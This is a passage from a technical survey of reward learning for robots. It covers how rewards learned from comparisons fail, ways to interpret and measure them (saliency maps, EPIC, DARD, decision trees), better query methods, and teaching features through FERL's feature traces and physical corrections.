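Tien and colleagues first tested the effect of *distractors*, inputs that have no effect on the true reward. In Reacher, these include the angles and rotation speeds of the joints. Removing them greatly improved performance, and performance fell almost linearly with the number left in. In Feeding, removing distractors did not help because the main error involved a relevant input. Someone also has to know which inputs are irrelevant before removing them, and some later methods use language to produce masks that remove these inputs.

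Larger networks did not reliably improve performance. Performance rose steadily with network size only in Feeding with the full dataset. In Reacher, it rose and then fell below its starting level, and on small datasets larger networks did worse. In a separate Feeding test with all relevant inputs visible, a learned reward led to 97.3% success, compared with 60% in the main experiment. The reported KL divergence for that run is identical to the one for a network with three layers of 256 units, so the larger network probably explains the difference. The data were apparently good enough for Feeding, but a designer could not have told from held-out accuracy that the smaller network was inadequate.

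Even a small share of wrong answers sharply reduced performance, while test accuracy stayed high. The researchers simulated people who choose according to the Boltzmann model, give less weight to the early part of a trajectory, skip pairs in which both options are bad, or press the wrong button 10% of the time. The Boltzmann chooser got fewer than 3% of the pairs wrong, and the reward learned from its answers was at least as accurate on the test as the one learned from perfect answers. Some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than rewards trained on less data with 98.5% accuracy.

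A learned reward can also fail when the person cares about something the reward model can't see. When the reward model in Feeding had no information about where the food was, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward, so the failure came from learning the reward from comparisons without that information.

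In the Itch Scratching task, more data, larger networks, perfect answers to the comparisons and the removal of distractors all failed to produce a robot that could scratch. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the previous contact and does not press too hard. The network had all the numbers needed to work this out, including those from the previous time step. Adding one hand-written input that indicated whether a scratch had just happened improved performance drastically. This is strong evidence that a good feature can matter more than additional comparisons, at least when the feature depends on several conditions at once.

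### Saliency maps

A *saliency map* shows how sensitive a network's output is to each of its inputs. The simplest kind is the gradient, ∂R/∂x, which measures how much the reward changes when input x increases slightly. In Feeding, the gradient for the spoon's front-to-back position should change sign at the mouth, but Tien and colleagues found that it stayed nearly constant, so the gradient alone revealed the error. In Reacher, the gradient for joint speed was small and looked harmless, so they also had to plot how much each input varied during a trajectory to see that the robot was reaching enormous speeds.

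Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, had earlier combined such maps with *counterfactual inputs*, made-up situations that test a guess about what the network computes. In one small grid world, an agent earned a reward for stepping onto a goal block, which the agent then hid from view. The map suggested that the learned reward depended only on whether a goal block was visible after the move. To test this, the researchers removed the block, and the reward rose to nearly 1, as if the agent had reached it. With two blocks, the reward stayed near zero even when the agent reached one of them.

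Yet a policy trained on this wrong reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, including in a new world with two goals. A saliency map can show that a reward will change when the scene changes, but not whether that change will affect behavior. Michaud and colleagues point out that the wrong reward would fail badly if the agent could reach an object that destroyed all the goals.

Maps of images need even more interpretation. In the video game Seaquest, the learned reward depended mainly on the score display, which is easy to recognize, but in other cases the reader has to guess which concept a patch of pixels stands for. *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, a 2019 study of saliency maps for game-playing policies, warns that altering pixels can create images on which the network's output may not be meaningful. It treats the maps as a source of hypotheses that still need testing.

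### Measuring the distance to the true reward

When experimenters know the true reward, they can measure how far the learned one is from it. Comparing the two rewards' values directly doesn't work, because doubling a reward or adding h(s) − γh(s′), the term from Kang's lecture note, changes its values but not the best behavior. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces the *EPIC distance*, which neither change affects.

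EPIC first converts each reward to a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. When h(s) − γh(s′) replaces R, and m is the average of h, the four terms become h(s) − γh(s′), γh(s′) − γ²m, −h(s) + γm, and −γm + γ²m. They add up to zero, which is why the extra term disappears.

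The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the *coverage distribution*. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

It is 0 for rewards that always produce the same behavior, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

Tien and colleagues used EPIC, which measures the distance between reward functions, to compare a small reward network with a larger one. On the states in the preference data, the larger network was slightly closer to the true reward (0.210 against 0.233). On the states that robots visited during reinforcement learning, it was further away (0.707 against 0.598). Its correlation with the true reward fell from about 0.91 on the first set of states to zero on the second.

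The choice of coverage distribution therefore determines what EPIC can detect. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a reward called Mirage, which matched the true reward in a maze except near one remote spot, where it was higher than at the goal. Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.017 when measured on random movements, compared with 0.069 for a reward learned from preferences. But a policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4, while one trained on the preference reward scored −5.6, close to the −5.2 for the true reward. When the distance was measured on a mixture of random and expert movements, which reached the remote spot more often, it rose to 0.397 for Mirage.

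The loss from optimizing the wrong reward provably shrinks to zero as its EPIC distance from the true reward does, provided that the coverage distribution includes the transitions that the optimal policies make. The bound is proportional to K, which measures how much more often those policies make a transition than it appears in the coverage distribution. If one of those policies takes the robot through a transition that the distribution omits, no finite K exists and the guarantee doesn't apply. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of EPIC's type is *sound*, which would require it to bound the loss relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve.

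Another weakness comes from the random draws in the first step, which pair states that could never follow each other. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward gives arbitrary values to such transitions because its training data included nothing like them. In their version of Reacher, EPIC placed a reward learned from preferences closer to the true reward than one learned from reward values (0.165 against 0.182), although the policy trained on the first scored only 32.8 and the policy trained on the second scored 82.3. Their alternative, DARD, uses a model of the environment to draw more realistic transitions, and it ranked the two rewards correctly. DARD works poorly when all the moves available from a state have nearly the same reward, as they often do for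 robots that act in very short time steps.

All these distances require a ground-truth reward or a trusted substitute. They are useful for comparing algorithms in a laboratory, but the owner of a household robot has no such reward to compare with.

### Rewards built as trees

Instead of explaining a network afterwards, one can train a model that is easier to read. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, returned to the decision tree, which Levine and colleagues had used in FIRL. Nobody has to supply yes-or-no conditions here. Each branching point computes a probability of going left from the raw inputs x,

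p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(w · x + b)))

and learns the weights w and the offset b from comparisons. Each end point of the tree has a reward. During training, the tree's output is the average of these rewards, weighted by the probability of reaching each end point, which allows ordinary gradient methods to adjust everything together. Afterwards, one can use only the most probable path, which a person can follow from top to bottom.

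Kalra and Brown learned a decision-tree reward for CartPole, a simulation in which a cart has to keep a pole upright without leaving its track. The training trajectories came from random actions, and the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the end of the track. The tree's three branching points depended mostly on the angle of the pole, and none of them captured the limits of the track.

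Leaving out the track limits made no difference in the usual starting position, where the policy balanced the pole for all 200 steps. When the cart started near the edge of the track, the average score fell to 7.7, against 172 for a policy trained on the true reward. A neural network had the same flaw and scored 20.7. The researchers could see the flaw in the tree before any reinforcement learning, but a reader would have to know already that the track limits matter to notice that they are missing.

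The trees for the video game Beam Rider were harder to interpret because the inputs were images, so the researchers looked at the screens that each branching point sent most firmly to the left or right. One tree gave no reward to screens with a yellow flash, which appears both when the player destroys an enemy and when the player loses a life. Policies trained on the tree rewards moved to one side and never fired. Policies trained on a neural-network reward did the same, and that reward's flaw became visible only after the policies were trained.

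The trees had this advantage but performed worse than the neural network. On Beam Rider, the best tree's average score, leaving out extreme runs, was 94.9, and the neural network's was 254.9. On Breakout, the scores were 29.3 and 48.9. These tree scores came from averaging over all the end points, so a person could no longer trace a reward to one path. In another test with images of handwritten digits, a tree four levels deep performed well but was already hard to understand.

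### Better comparisons

If the data don't cover the states that a robot will visit, an obvious fix is to collect data there. Tien and colleagues tried this by taking ten trajectories from the latest policy, comparing them with each other and with the old ones, and updating both the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, the learned reward still had a low test error and the policy still performed poorly. They call the attempt preliminary, and one such procedure doesn't show that new queries can't help.

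Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, studied how much one can do with a fixed set of trajectories. They built six small grid worlds with deliberate spurious correlations. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and is calm when it stops. If most agents in the data walk straight to the goal and stop there, calm water predicts success. If the learned reward then favors calm water, an agent can get that reward by standing still anywhere, without reaching the goal.

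The IMPEC method keeps a ranked list of trajectories. It chooses the next trajectory by *information gain*, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward network's parameters. The person then compares that trajectory with a few already on the list until its place is clear. Because preferences are transitive, its place also shows how it compares with the rest of the list. In most tasks, IMPEC used up to 300 answers, half for random pairs and half for ranking.

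| Task | Average return, standard method | Average return, IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 12.90 | 18.13 | 0.10 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.17 | 11.78 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.70 | 17.65 | 0.08 |
| Lava, goal moves | 3.51 | 7.21 | 0.01 |
| Fetch a key | 10.60 | 11.52 | 0.26 |
| Go to a door | 1.58 | 1.67 | 0.37 |

IMPEC has the better average in every case, but with five runs per task only one difference is clear. In a test with 25 runs, IMPEC failed twice and the standard method six times. Choosing queries by information gain without the ranked list also failed six times, so active selection alone was not enough. The standard method became as consistent as IMPEC only with 1,500 comparisons, five times IMPEC's total. The simulated answers contained little noise, and a wrong answer could do more harm in IMPEC because IMPEC derives other preferences from it.

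IMPEC makes better use of the answers but does not add new states. Tien and colleagues had already compared every pair of their trajectories, so transitivity could not have given their network any more information. The method should help most when the collection contains a few revealing trajectories, such as one in which an agent stands still in the wrong place, that random comparisons would seldom include.

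### Reasons and failures

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that should always handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube had the same color throughout each task in training, and they swapped the colors for the test. With camera images as input, a standard reward for picking up the cube was 83% accurate before the swap and 17% after it. Guessing would give 50%, so the reward relied mostly on color. But when the input was the simulator's state instead of images, the standard reward for pushing a cube was still 98.7% accurate after the swap.

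Their method, ReCouPLe, adds a short reason to each answer, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector ψ, and a network turns the trajectory into a vector φ. The method splits φ into a part that points along ψ and a remainder at right angles to it:

φ∥ = ((φ · ψ) / (ψ · ψ)) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

Training requires the reward from φ∥ alone to explain the person's choice. In one version, training also pushes the two trajectories towards equal reward from φ⊥, so that color cannot account for the preference. When the method learned picking and pushing together from images, accuracy on picking after the swap rose to 71%, and with four tasks it reached 96%. Some of that improvement came from the tasks themselves, since the larger cube was red in two of them and blue in the other two. Standard training on the same four tasks reached 53%.

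More comparisons made little difference to the standard methods, which agrees with the results from 2022. When answers came with reasons, accuracy on picking from state inputs rose from 82% with 1,000 comparisons per task to 91% with 2,000. It was still 78% when only a quarter of the 1,000 answers came with a reason. But the experiments were all in simulation, and a program supplied the reasons. Real people may give vague reasons, or reasons that didn't decide their choice.

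Another remedy is to include more bad behavior in the data. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three general-purpose reward models on videos of real robots that people had scored. The models ranked pairs of attempts as people did 72% to 77% of the time for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for using tools. In one video, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl, which it had been instructed to avoid, and all three models gave the attempt high rewards. Tian and colleagues attribute this to training data that consist mostly of successes, because failures are expensive to collect and researchers often discard them. When they showed one of the models videos of real failures before it scored new attempts, its rankings agreed better with people's and it made fewer serious mistakes of this kind.

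## Teaching a robot one feature at a time

In the scratching task, one hand-written input helped the robot more than tens of thousands of comparisons had. Most robot owners can't write such an input, but they may be able to teach it by moving the robot's arm. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) introduced a method for this, called FERL, which Bobu and colleagues extended and tested in 2022. The robot learns each feature separately, from movements that concern only that feature, and then learns the weights.

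### Why not ask for numbers?

Bobu and colleagues rejected the most direct way to teach a feature, which is to put the arm in many positions and ask the person for a number each time, such as 0.2 for a hand ten centimetres from the laptop. A neural network could then learn the feature by ordinary regression, but the robot would need a very large set of labels, and people are unreliable at putting precise numbers on what they want.

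More recent evidence supports them, with a qualification. In *Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025), 20 novices used a slider to score eight movements of a small two-jointed arm, which then learned from the scores to reach a target. Half practised without feedback and did not improve significantly. The other half saw the ideal score next to their own during practice, and their error fell by 83%. But the ideal scores came from a formula that penalized large movements even when they reached the target, so some of the early error came from not knowing the formula. This kind of training also requires someone to know the right scores already, and nobody does when owners teach a robot their own preferences.

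Coarser labels are easier to give. In *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (Bobu, Paxton and colleagues, 2021), the robot asks only for a 0 or a 1 to indicate, for instance, whether one object is above another. An expert could label 100 scenes in two minutes. The robot still needed about 500 labels, which a program supplied in these tests, to reach 80% accuracy. It needed so many partly because random scenes rarely show the concept. For seven of the nine concepts, positive examples were on average only 8% as common as negative ones.

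### Feature traces

In FERL, the person gives the robot *feature traces*. To teach closeness to the laptop, the person holds the robot's hand above the middle of the laptop and moves it outwards until the distance feels comfortable. The robot records the states along the way. The person never gives a number and only has to make sure that the feature keeps falling. In symbols, a trace is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ in which

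φ(sᵢ) ≥ φ(sⱼ) whenever i < j

The method also assumes that every trace for a feature starts at the feature's highest value and ends at its lowest. Without this assumption, the robot could order the states within each trace but could not compare one trace with another.

Bobu and colleagues taught six features this way:

| Feature | What it measures | How a trace runs |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Height of the hand above the table | From high up down to the table |
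| Coffee | Tilt of the cup | From upside down to upright |
| Laptop | Horizontal closeness to the laptop, within 30 cm | From above the laptop outwards |
| Laptop in a new place | The same, tested with the laptop somewhere new | The same, with the laptop in several places |
| Proxemics | Closeness to a person, reaching three times as far in front as to the side | From in front of the person to the edge of an imagined ellipse |
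| Between objects | Closeness to two objects and, more weakly, to the line between them | Several kinds, some with percentages |

Varying the traces matters more than collecting many of them, since repeating one trace ten times teaches the robot nothing new. For the laptop, the traces should start at different heights and move away in different directions.

The last feature in the table is an exception to the rule about common starting values, because a hand between the two objects is in a moderately bad place, not the worst one. The person can therefore give the start or end of a trace a percentage. Suppose the feature runs from 0 to 1 and the person rates a start between the objects at 60%. The algorithm adds 0.4, the shortfall from 1, to the network's value for that state before comparing it with the value for a start directly above an object. The values match when the network gives 0.6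 to the state between the objects and 1 to the state above one.

### From traces to a feature

The network learns from pairs of states. The Bradley-Terry model, applied to one feature instead of a whole reward, gives the probability that the feature is higher in state s than in state s′:

P(s ≻ s′) = exp φ(s) / (exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′))

For pairs from the same trace, where s comes before s′, training minimizes the *order loss*

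L_order = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′)

A pair contributes 0.31 if the earlier state's value is higher by 1, 0.69 if the values are equal and 1.31 if the earlier state's value is lower by 1. For pairs of starts, and for pairs of ends, the network should be unable to tell which value is higher, so P should be one half. The *equality loss* is

L_equal = −Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)]

A pair contributes a minimum of 1.39 when its two values are equal, and 1.63 when they differ by 1 in either direction. The total loss is L_order + λL_equal, with λ = 10.

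A trace in these experiments had 31 states on average. Each state pairs with every later one, which gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs. Ten traces of that length give 4,650 ordered pairs but only 90 equality pairs (45 pairs of starts and 45 pairs of ends). With so few equality pairs, training could settle on a feature whose starting values differed widely between traces. Bobu and colleagues therefore entered each equality pair five times and gave it ten times the weight. This makes the 90 pairs count for about as much as 4,500, close to the number of ordered pairs.

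The 465 pairs amount to one ranking of 31 states, which carries about 113 bits of information, while the answer to a preference query carries at most one. The actual gain is smaller than this difference because neighboring states on a smooth path are nearly identical.

The feature network has two layers of 64 units, or about 6,000 adjustable parameters for 27 inputs. A final softplus function keeps the output positive. During training, the algorithm tracks the largest and smallest outputs over the training data and uses them to normalize the feature. Without normalization, one feature could run from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 50, and their weights in the reward would not reflect their relative importance.

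The order of the states and the values at the end points don't fully determine the shape of the feature. For example, closeness to the laptop and the square of closeness put all states in the same order, and after normalization both equal 1 above the laptop and 0 at thirty centimetres. At twenty centimetres, however, closeness is 0.33 and its square is 0.11. The traces provide no direct evidence for either shape, so the result depends on the loss function and the network's bias toward smooth functions. A robot that trades this feature against path length will pass closer to the laptop under one shape than under the other.

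### Tests on a seven-joint arm

For the main tests, an expert who knew the algorithm recorded 20 traces for each feature on a real arm, and 40 for the two hardest. Bobu and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of different sizes, ten times for each size. They then compared each learned feature with the true formula on 10,000 states spread evenly over everything the arm could reach. They divided the mean squared error by that of an untrained network, so a score of 1 means the network did no better than an untrained one.

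Four traces were enough for the table and laptop features. Others needed more, especially "between objects". With ten traces, most of the learned features closely resembled the true ones, including the one for a laptop in a new place, but "between objects" had only the right general shape. With more traces, the error fell and depended less on which traces the network received.

This is a harder test than the held-out comparisons on which Tien and colleagues' rewards scored above 90%, because many of the 10,000 states were far from any trace. But the researchers made the task easier by giving each network only positions or only orientations, whichever the feature depended on. The statistical tests also compared the features only with untrained networks, which are a weak baseline.

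In *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration*, a second group (Ngui, McBeth and colleagues, 2024) repeated part of the work on a different arm. They taught the table, laptop and proxemics features both on the real arm and on a virtual one seen through a headset. Over ten trials with ten traces each, errors were comparable for the two methods. The laptop feature had lower error when taught in the headset, where a translucent column marked the space above the laptop and made it easier to start traces in the right place. The learned proxemics feature covered too wide an area around the person, perhaps because the teacher wanted more distance than the true formula required.

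A virtual arm also removes a practical problem with traces, which have to begin in the states the robot should avoid. On a real arm, someone teaching the coffee feature has to start with the cup upside down.

### Twelve people with a mouse

Bobu and colleagues also tested whether people unfamiliar with the algorithm could teach features. Because of the pandemic, they ran this study online, with a simulated arm that participants dragged with a cursor. The 12 participants, 11 of them men, were aged 18 to 30, and all had a technical background. They watched a video, read a manual and spent ten minutes practising on a feature for distance to a person. During practice, they saw a plot of the correct feature and then one of the feature they had taught, and the researchers explained what had gone wrong. Each participant then gave ten traces for each of three features (table, laptop and proxemics)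 without further feedback.

The participants' features had far lower errors than untrained networks (p < .0001). They had somewhat higher errors than features the researchers taught in the same simulator, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .096).

That result doesn't show that the participants taught as well as the experts. If the two groups were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear in about one study in ten, so the result is weak evidence of a real difference. With 12 participants, a moderate difference can easily miss the usual significance threshold of .05. To show equality, the researchers would have had to set in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter, and then show that the data ruled out anything larger. The comparison group was also less varied than it looks, because the 12 expert features for each task came from random halves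 of the same 20 traces. Any two of them shared five traces on average.

Bobu and colleagues expected novices to do worse and concluded only that the novices' features kept much of the signal. The remaining errors mattered when the robot had to combine several of these features into a reward.

Participants mostly said they knew which traces to give but had trouble giving them. One "found it frustrating doing that with a mouse". A real arm might be easier to guide, though the study doesn't show this. It also doesn't show whether people can teach features they think of themselves, because the researchers told participants what to teach.

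### Too many inputs

Traces can contain spurious correlations, as demonstrations do, even though they were meant to avoid them by having the person vary only one thing on purpose. An arm can't move its hand without also moving its joints. As the hand leaves the laptop, the elbow straightens and the wrist gets closer to the edge of the table. Any of these changes is enough to put the 31 states of that trace in the right order.

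Traces in different directions rule out some of the wrong functions that would fit a single trace. Let x be the hand's position in metres to the right of the laptop's center. The function −x correctly orders a trace that runs right from x = 0 to x = 0.3, but it gets every pair of states wrong on a trace that runs left to x = −0.3. Minus the distance from the center, −|x|, orders both traces correctly. With more inputs, there are more wrong functions to rule out, and ten traces may not be enough.

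Bobu and colleagues tried four sets of inputs:

| Number of inputs | What they contain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | Joint angles, positions of joints and objects, orientations of all joints | The network often relied on spurious correlations |
| 36 | Positions of joints and objects, orientation of the hand | Much worse features for proxemics and for the laptop in a new place |
| 27 | Positions of joints and objects | Good features, except for the detail of "between objects" |
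| 9 | Positions of the hand and two objects | The detail of "between objects" came out too |

The seven joint angles and the positions of the objects, 13 numbers in all, determine everything else in the table. A network could compute the hand's position from the angles, but the features improved significantly when the researchers did this hard calculation in advance. Extra inputs made the features worse, however, when they gave the network more ways to fit the same traces.

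Someone still has to choose the inputs, although Bobu and colleagues automated the choice between positions and orientations for the 36 inputs. Their algorithm trains one network on positions and another on orientations for ten rounds, using half of the traces, and checks which does better on the other half. It then trains a network with the better inputs on all the traces. This picked the right inputs about 85% of the time and solved the problem with the two features that had been affected most. But the results varied more from run to run, because a wrong choice left the network without the information it needed. The test can only detect spurious correlations that differ between the two halves of the traces.

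The robot could also ask the person which inputs matter. In their 2021 work on concepts, Bobu, Paxton and colleagues tested asking whether the concept concerns a single object, whether absolute or relative positions matter, and whether size matters. Using the answers to remove inputs sped up learning for all nine concepts. They also tested a way to learn concepts from much larger inputs. The robot first learns a concept from object positions in a simulator, then uses it to label 80,000 simulated scenes, and trains a second network on those scenes' *point clouds*, the sets of surface points that a depth camera records. For most concepts, the second network classified at least 80% of test scenes correctly after 500 labels from the simulated person. Networks that learned directly from point clouds did no better than chance on the six concepts that involve how an object is used, such as which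 way up a bowl goes.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

If the laptop doesn't move, traces can't separate it from its spot on the table any better than demonstrations can. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, tested a harder version of this problem, in which the laptop stood next to a cup that the robot did not need to avoid. They compared FERL's network with three new models. None of the four learned from arm movements that the feature concerned the laptop. All gave high values around the original positions of both the laptop and the cup.

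They then reversed the procedure, keeping the robot's motion fixed while the teacher moved the laptop away. Because nothing else changed, only the laptop could explain the drop in the feature's value. With these traces, one model learned a feature similar to the true one. That model receives each object's type, its position relative to the hand and its distance from the hand. Two models that had to work out such relations themselves gave high values over too wide an area. FERL's network, which takes a single list of positions, still did not connect the feature with the laptop.

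The new traces supplied the missing information, but the model succeeded partly because its designer knew that distances to objects would matter. Distance to the laptop is almost the feature itself. Bobu and colleagues had handled a simpler case by moving the laptop between ordinary traces, which requires no new model. The 2026 study also had no outside participants; the researchers gave all the traces.

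Ngui and colleagues also taught a feature that applied only when the robot carried an open cup. For a closed cup, they added "no preference" traces, along which the feature should stay constant. FERL learned the same feature for both cups because its inputs did not include whether a cup was open. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features*, a 2025 paper, addresses this dependence on context.

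### Features that are hard to trace

Some features don't suit traces. People may know when a robot makes them uncomfortable without knowing which movement would lead from the most discomfort to the least. Slowing down near objects is also hard to teach by moving an arm through a few positions, and the inputs in these experiments didn't include speed.

Abrupt features cause a different problem. Suppose the robot must never cross a line on the table, so the feature is 1 on the forbidden side and 0 on the other. A trace of 31 states has 15 on the forbidden side and 16 on the allowed side. Only 15 × 16 = 240 of the 465 pairs of states differ in their true value. The other 225 pairs are equal, but the order loss is still lower when the network gives the earlier state a higher value. This pushes the network towards a gradual change where the feature should jump from 1 to 0. The person could give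 many short traces that cross the line, but Bobu and colleagues expect people to find such features cumbersome to teach.

### Looking at a learned feature

A feature taught on its own should be easier to check than one a network formed while learning a whole reward, because the person knows what it ought to look like. For example, a plot of closeness to the laptop over the table should show a round hill centered on the laptop. Bobu and colleagues suggest showing people such a plot, or examples of the behavior the feature produces, and letting them accept or reject the feature.

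The user study provides only indirect evidence that this would work. After teaching, participants saw plots of their traces and learned features, and tended to become more confident that they had taught well. Those who did better than average on all three features were already more certain of their success than the others before they saw the plots (p = .001). But the researchers did not show participants deliberately faulty features to see whether they would reject them.

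The maps in the 2022 paper can also hide errors because they show two dimensions and average over the rest. If a feature's value above the laptop were 1 with the elbow raised and 0.2 with it lowered, and both positions were equally common, the map would show 0.6. A person would see a slightly low value in the right place and have no reason to suspect that the feature varies with the elbow's position.

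Plots of the training scene also can't show whether the hill is tied to the position of the laptop or to the spot on the table beneath it. Ngui and colleagues could see the difference because they plotted their features with the laptop in a new position, where the hill should have moved with it. A person checking a taught feature would have to think of moving the laptop and then plot the feature again.

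## Combining taught features into a reward

A taught feature has no effect on the robot's behavior until it has a weight. FERL, the method based on feature traces, can set weights online or offline. Online, a person pushes the robot while it is carrying out a task with an incomplete set of features. The robot uses the push to detect that a feature is missing and then to help set that feature's weight. Offline, the person first teaches every feature and then gives a few demonstrations, from which the robot learns all the weights.

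### Detecting a missing feature

A push lasts a moment, but the person usually wants the rest of the motion to change too. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats the push as a request for a different trajectory. The algorithm bends the planned path like an elastic band fixed at both ends, so the point the person pushed moves furthest and the points around it follow. It then measures the effect of the push as the difference in feature totals between the bent path and the planned one.

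A push usually affects some of the features the robot has, even if the robot lacks the one the person cares about. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, proposed a check that assumes people don't waste effort. Someone who wants the hand lower will push it down. If they push mostly sideways and the hand drops slightly, they were probably trying to change something else.

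The algorithm searches for the smallest push, u\*, that would have had the same effect on the known features as the actual push, u. It then estimates β, the measure of how consistently a person acts on a reward, from the difference in effort:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here ‖u‖² is the sum of the squared joint torques, k is the number of joints, and λ sets how heavily effort is penalized. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of the actual push, among pushes with the same effect, is roughly proportional to β^(k/2) exp(−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)). The formula gives the β that maximizes this expression.

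Suppose the robot's only feature is height, a push has two components (down and sideways), and λ = 1. A push of 1 down and 0.2 sideways has a squared size of 1.04. The most efficient alternative, 1 straight down, has a squared size of 1, so β = 2 / (2 × 0.04) = 25, and height explains the push well. If the sideways component is 4 instead, the squared size is 17 and β = 2 / (2 × 16) ≈ 0.06, so height explains the push badly.

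To test this on a real arm, the researchers had 12 people push the arm to correct the height of its hand, the hand's distance from them or the tilt of the cup. They then analyzed each push with different sets of known features, so the same push could be explained in one analysis and unexplained in another. On average, β was higher when the robot had the feature that the person was correcting (p = .0017). The result, F(1, 521) = 9.9, implies that this difference accounted for only about 2% of the variation in β. That figure probably understates how well a threshold would work, because β becomes very large when a push is almost perfectly efficient, and those values dominate the variation. But a difference in averages doesn't show how often a threshold would misclassify a push.

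The 2018 robot used β only to decide how much to learn. The less likely the known features were to explain a push, the less the robot changed its weights. In a study with 12 participants, this brought the robot's motion closer to the intended one when the relevant feature was missing (p = .001) and made almost no difference when it was present. Participants also reported less unintended learning, but they did not rate the robot as better at completing the task.

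The check can fail to detect a missing feature when a known feature happens to fit the demonstration. In a 2020 test with full demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to keep the cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from the body. Some of the paths also stayed clear of the laptop, and the robot inferred from one of them, with high confidence, that the person cared about the laptop. A robot that made this mistake would have no reason to ask about a new feature. More varied demonstrations can expose the error, because the laptop is unlikely to explain all of them.

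Another test shows how the check could raise a false alarm. The robot had a feature for distance from the table, and its formula favored bringing the hand down immediately and keeping it there, but people lowered the hand gradually. A single demonstration did not clearly identify the feature, although all 12 together did. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose their movements.

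### The online loop

FERL responds to a low β by asking for the missing feature. The steps, as Bobu and colleagues describe them in 2022, are:

1. The person pushes the arm, and the robot estimates β from the first moment of the push.
2. If β is 0.1 or higher, the robot skips to step 4 and updates its existing weights. Otherwise, it pauses and asks for feature traces.
3. The robot trains a network on the traces and adds the new feature with a weight of zero.
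4. The robot returns to the original push, calculates its effect on the features and updates a weight.
5. The arm goes back to where it was before the traces, if there were any, and continues along a newly planned path.

The weight update is

θ_new = θ + α(Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ))

where τ is the planned path, τ_H is the bent path and α is the step size. This is the rule for a reward. The 2022 paper prints a minus sign before α, which is correct for a cost that the robot minimizes.

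Suppose the robot has just learned closeness to the laptop. On the planned path, the closeness total is 3, and on the bent path it is 1. With a step size of 0.5, the new weight is

0 + 0.5 × (1 − 3) = −1

Under this weight, the bent path scores 2 points more for closeness than the original. The robot will prefer the bent path unless it loses more than 2 points on the other features. If it does, the robot may keep its old route, and the person will have to push again. A second push with the same effect would move the weight to −2. The steps don't shrink as the weight grows, so learning stops only when the person is satisfied and stops pushing.

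Losey and colleagues derive the rule from a compromise between fitting the push and staying close to the old weights. The new weights maximize

θ_new · (Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ)) − ‖θ_new − θ‖² / (2α)

The first term grows as the bent path's score rises further above the planned path's, and the second limits the change. In the example, the expression is −2θ_new − θ_new², which is largest at θ_new = −1.

A push can also change features that the person meant to leave alone. If the push away from the laptop raised the height total from 4 to 4.5, applying the rule to both features would add 0.25 to the weight on height, and the robot would then favor carrying the cup high. To avoid this, FERL updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, which after a round of teaching is the new one. Losey and colleagues had developed this restriction because people find it hard to push an arm with many joints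 without changing several features at once. With this restriction, someone who wants to change two features has to make a separate push for each.

The threshold of 0.1 applies only to this setup, because the size of β depends on λ and on the units of force. In 2020, the researchers had calibrated their estimates using pushes whose purpose they knew, and a new robot would need a similar calibration. Bobu and colleagues did not tune the FERL threshold extensively. They suggest recomputing β after adding the new feature to check whether it now explains the push. This could catch a badly taught feature before the robot acts on it.

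### Teaching everything first

In the offline setting, the robot starts with no features. The person teaches them one at a time, and the robot then learns their weights from demonstrations with maximum-entropy IRL, which compares the demonstrated feature totals with the expected ones.

FERL estimates the expected totals by finding the best path under the current weights for the start and goal of each demonstration. With one demonstration, the estimate comes from a single path, and the update has the same form as the update for a push, with the demonstration in place of the bent path. The algorithm repeats the estimate and update 50 times, planning new paths each time.

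A reward that combines three features has only three weights to learn, so very few demonstrations may be enough. But so few demonstrations may also leave some weights unclear, a problem Merker and colleagues address by having the robot ask for more.

### The comparison with deep IRL

Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with a deep IRL network that learned from the 27 position coordinates.

In the online tests, the robot lacked one relevant feature, which was closeness to the laptop, height above the table, or closeness to a person. It already had another relevant feature and the tilt of the cup, which had zero weight in the true reward. The two relevant features had equal weights. Deep IRL also received the known features, and the last layer of its network combined them with what it had learned from the coordinates.

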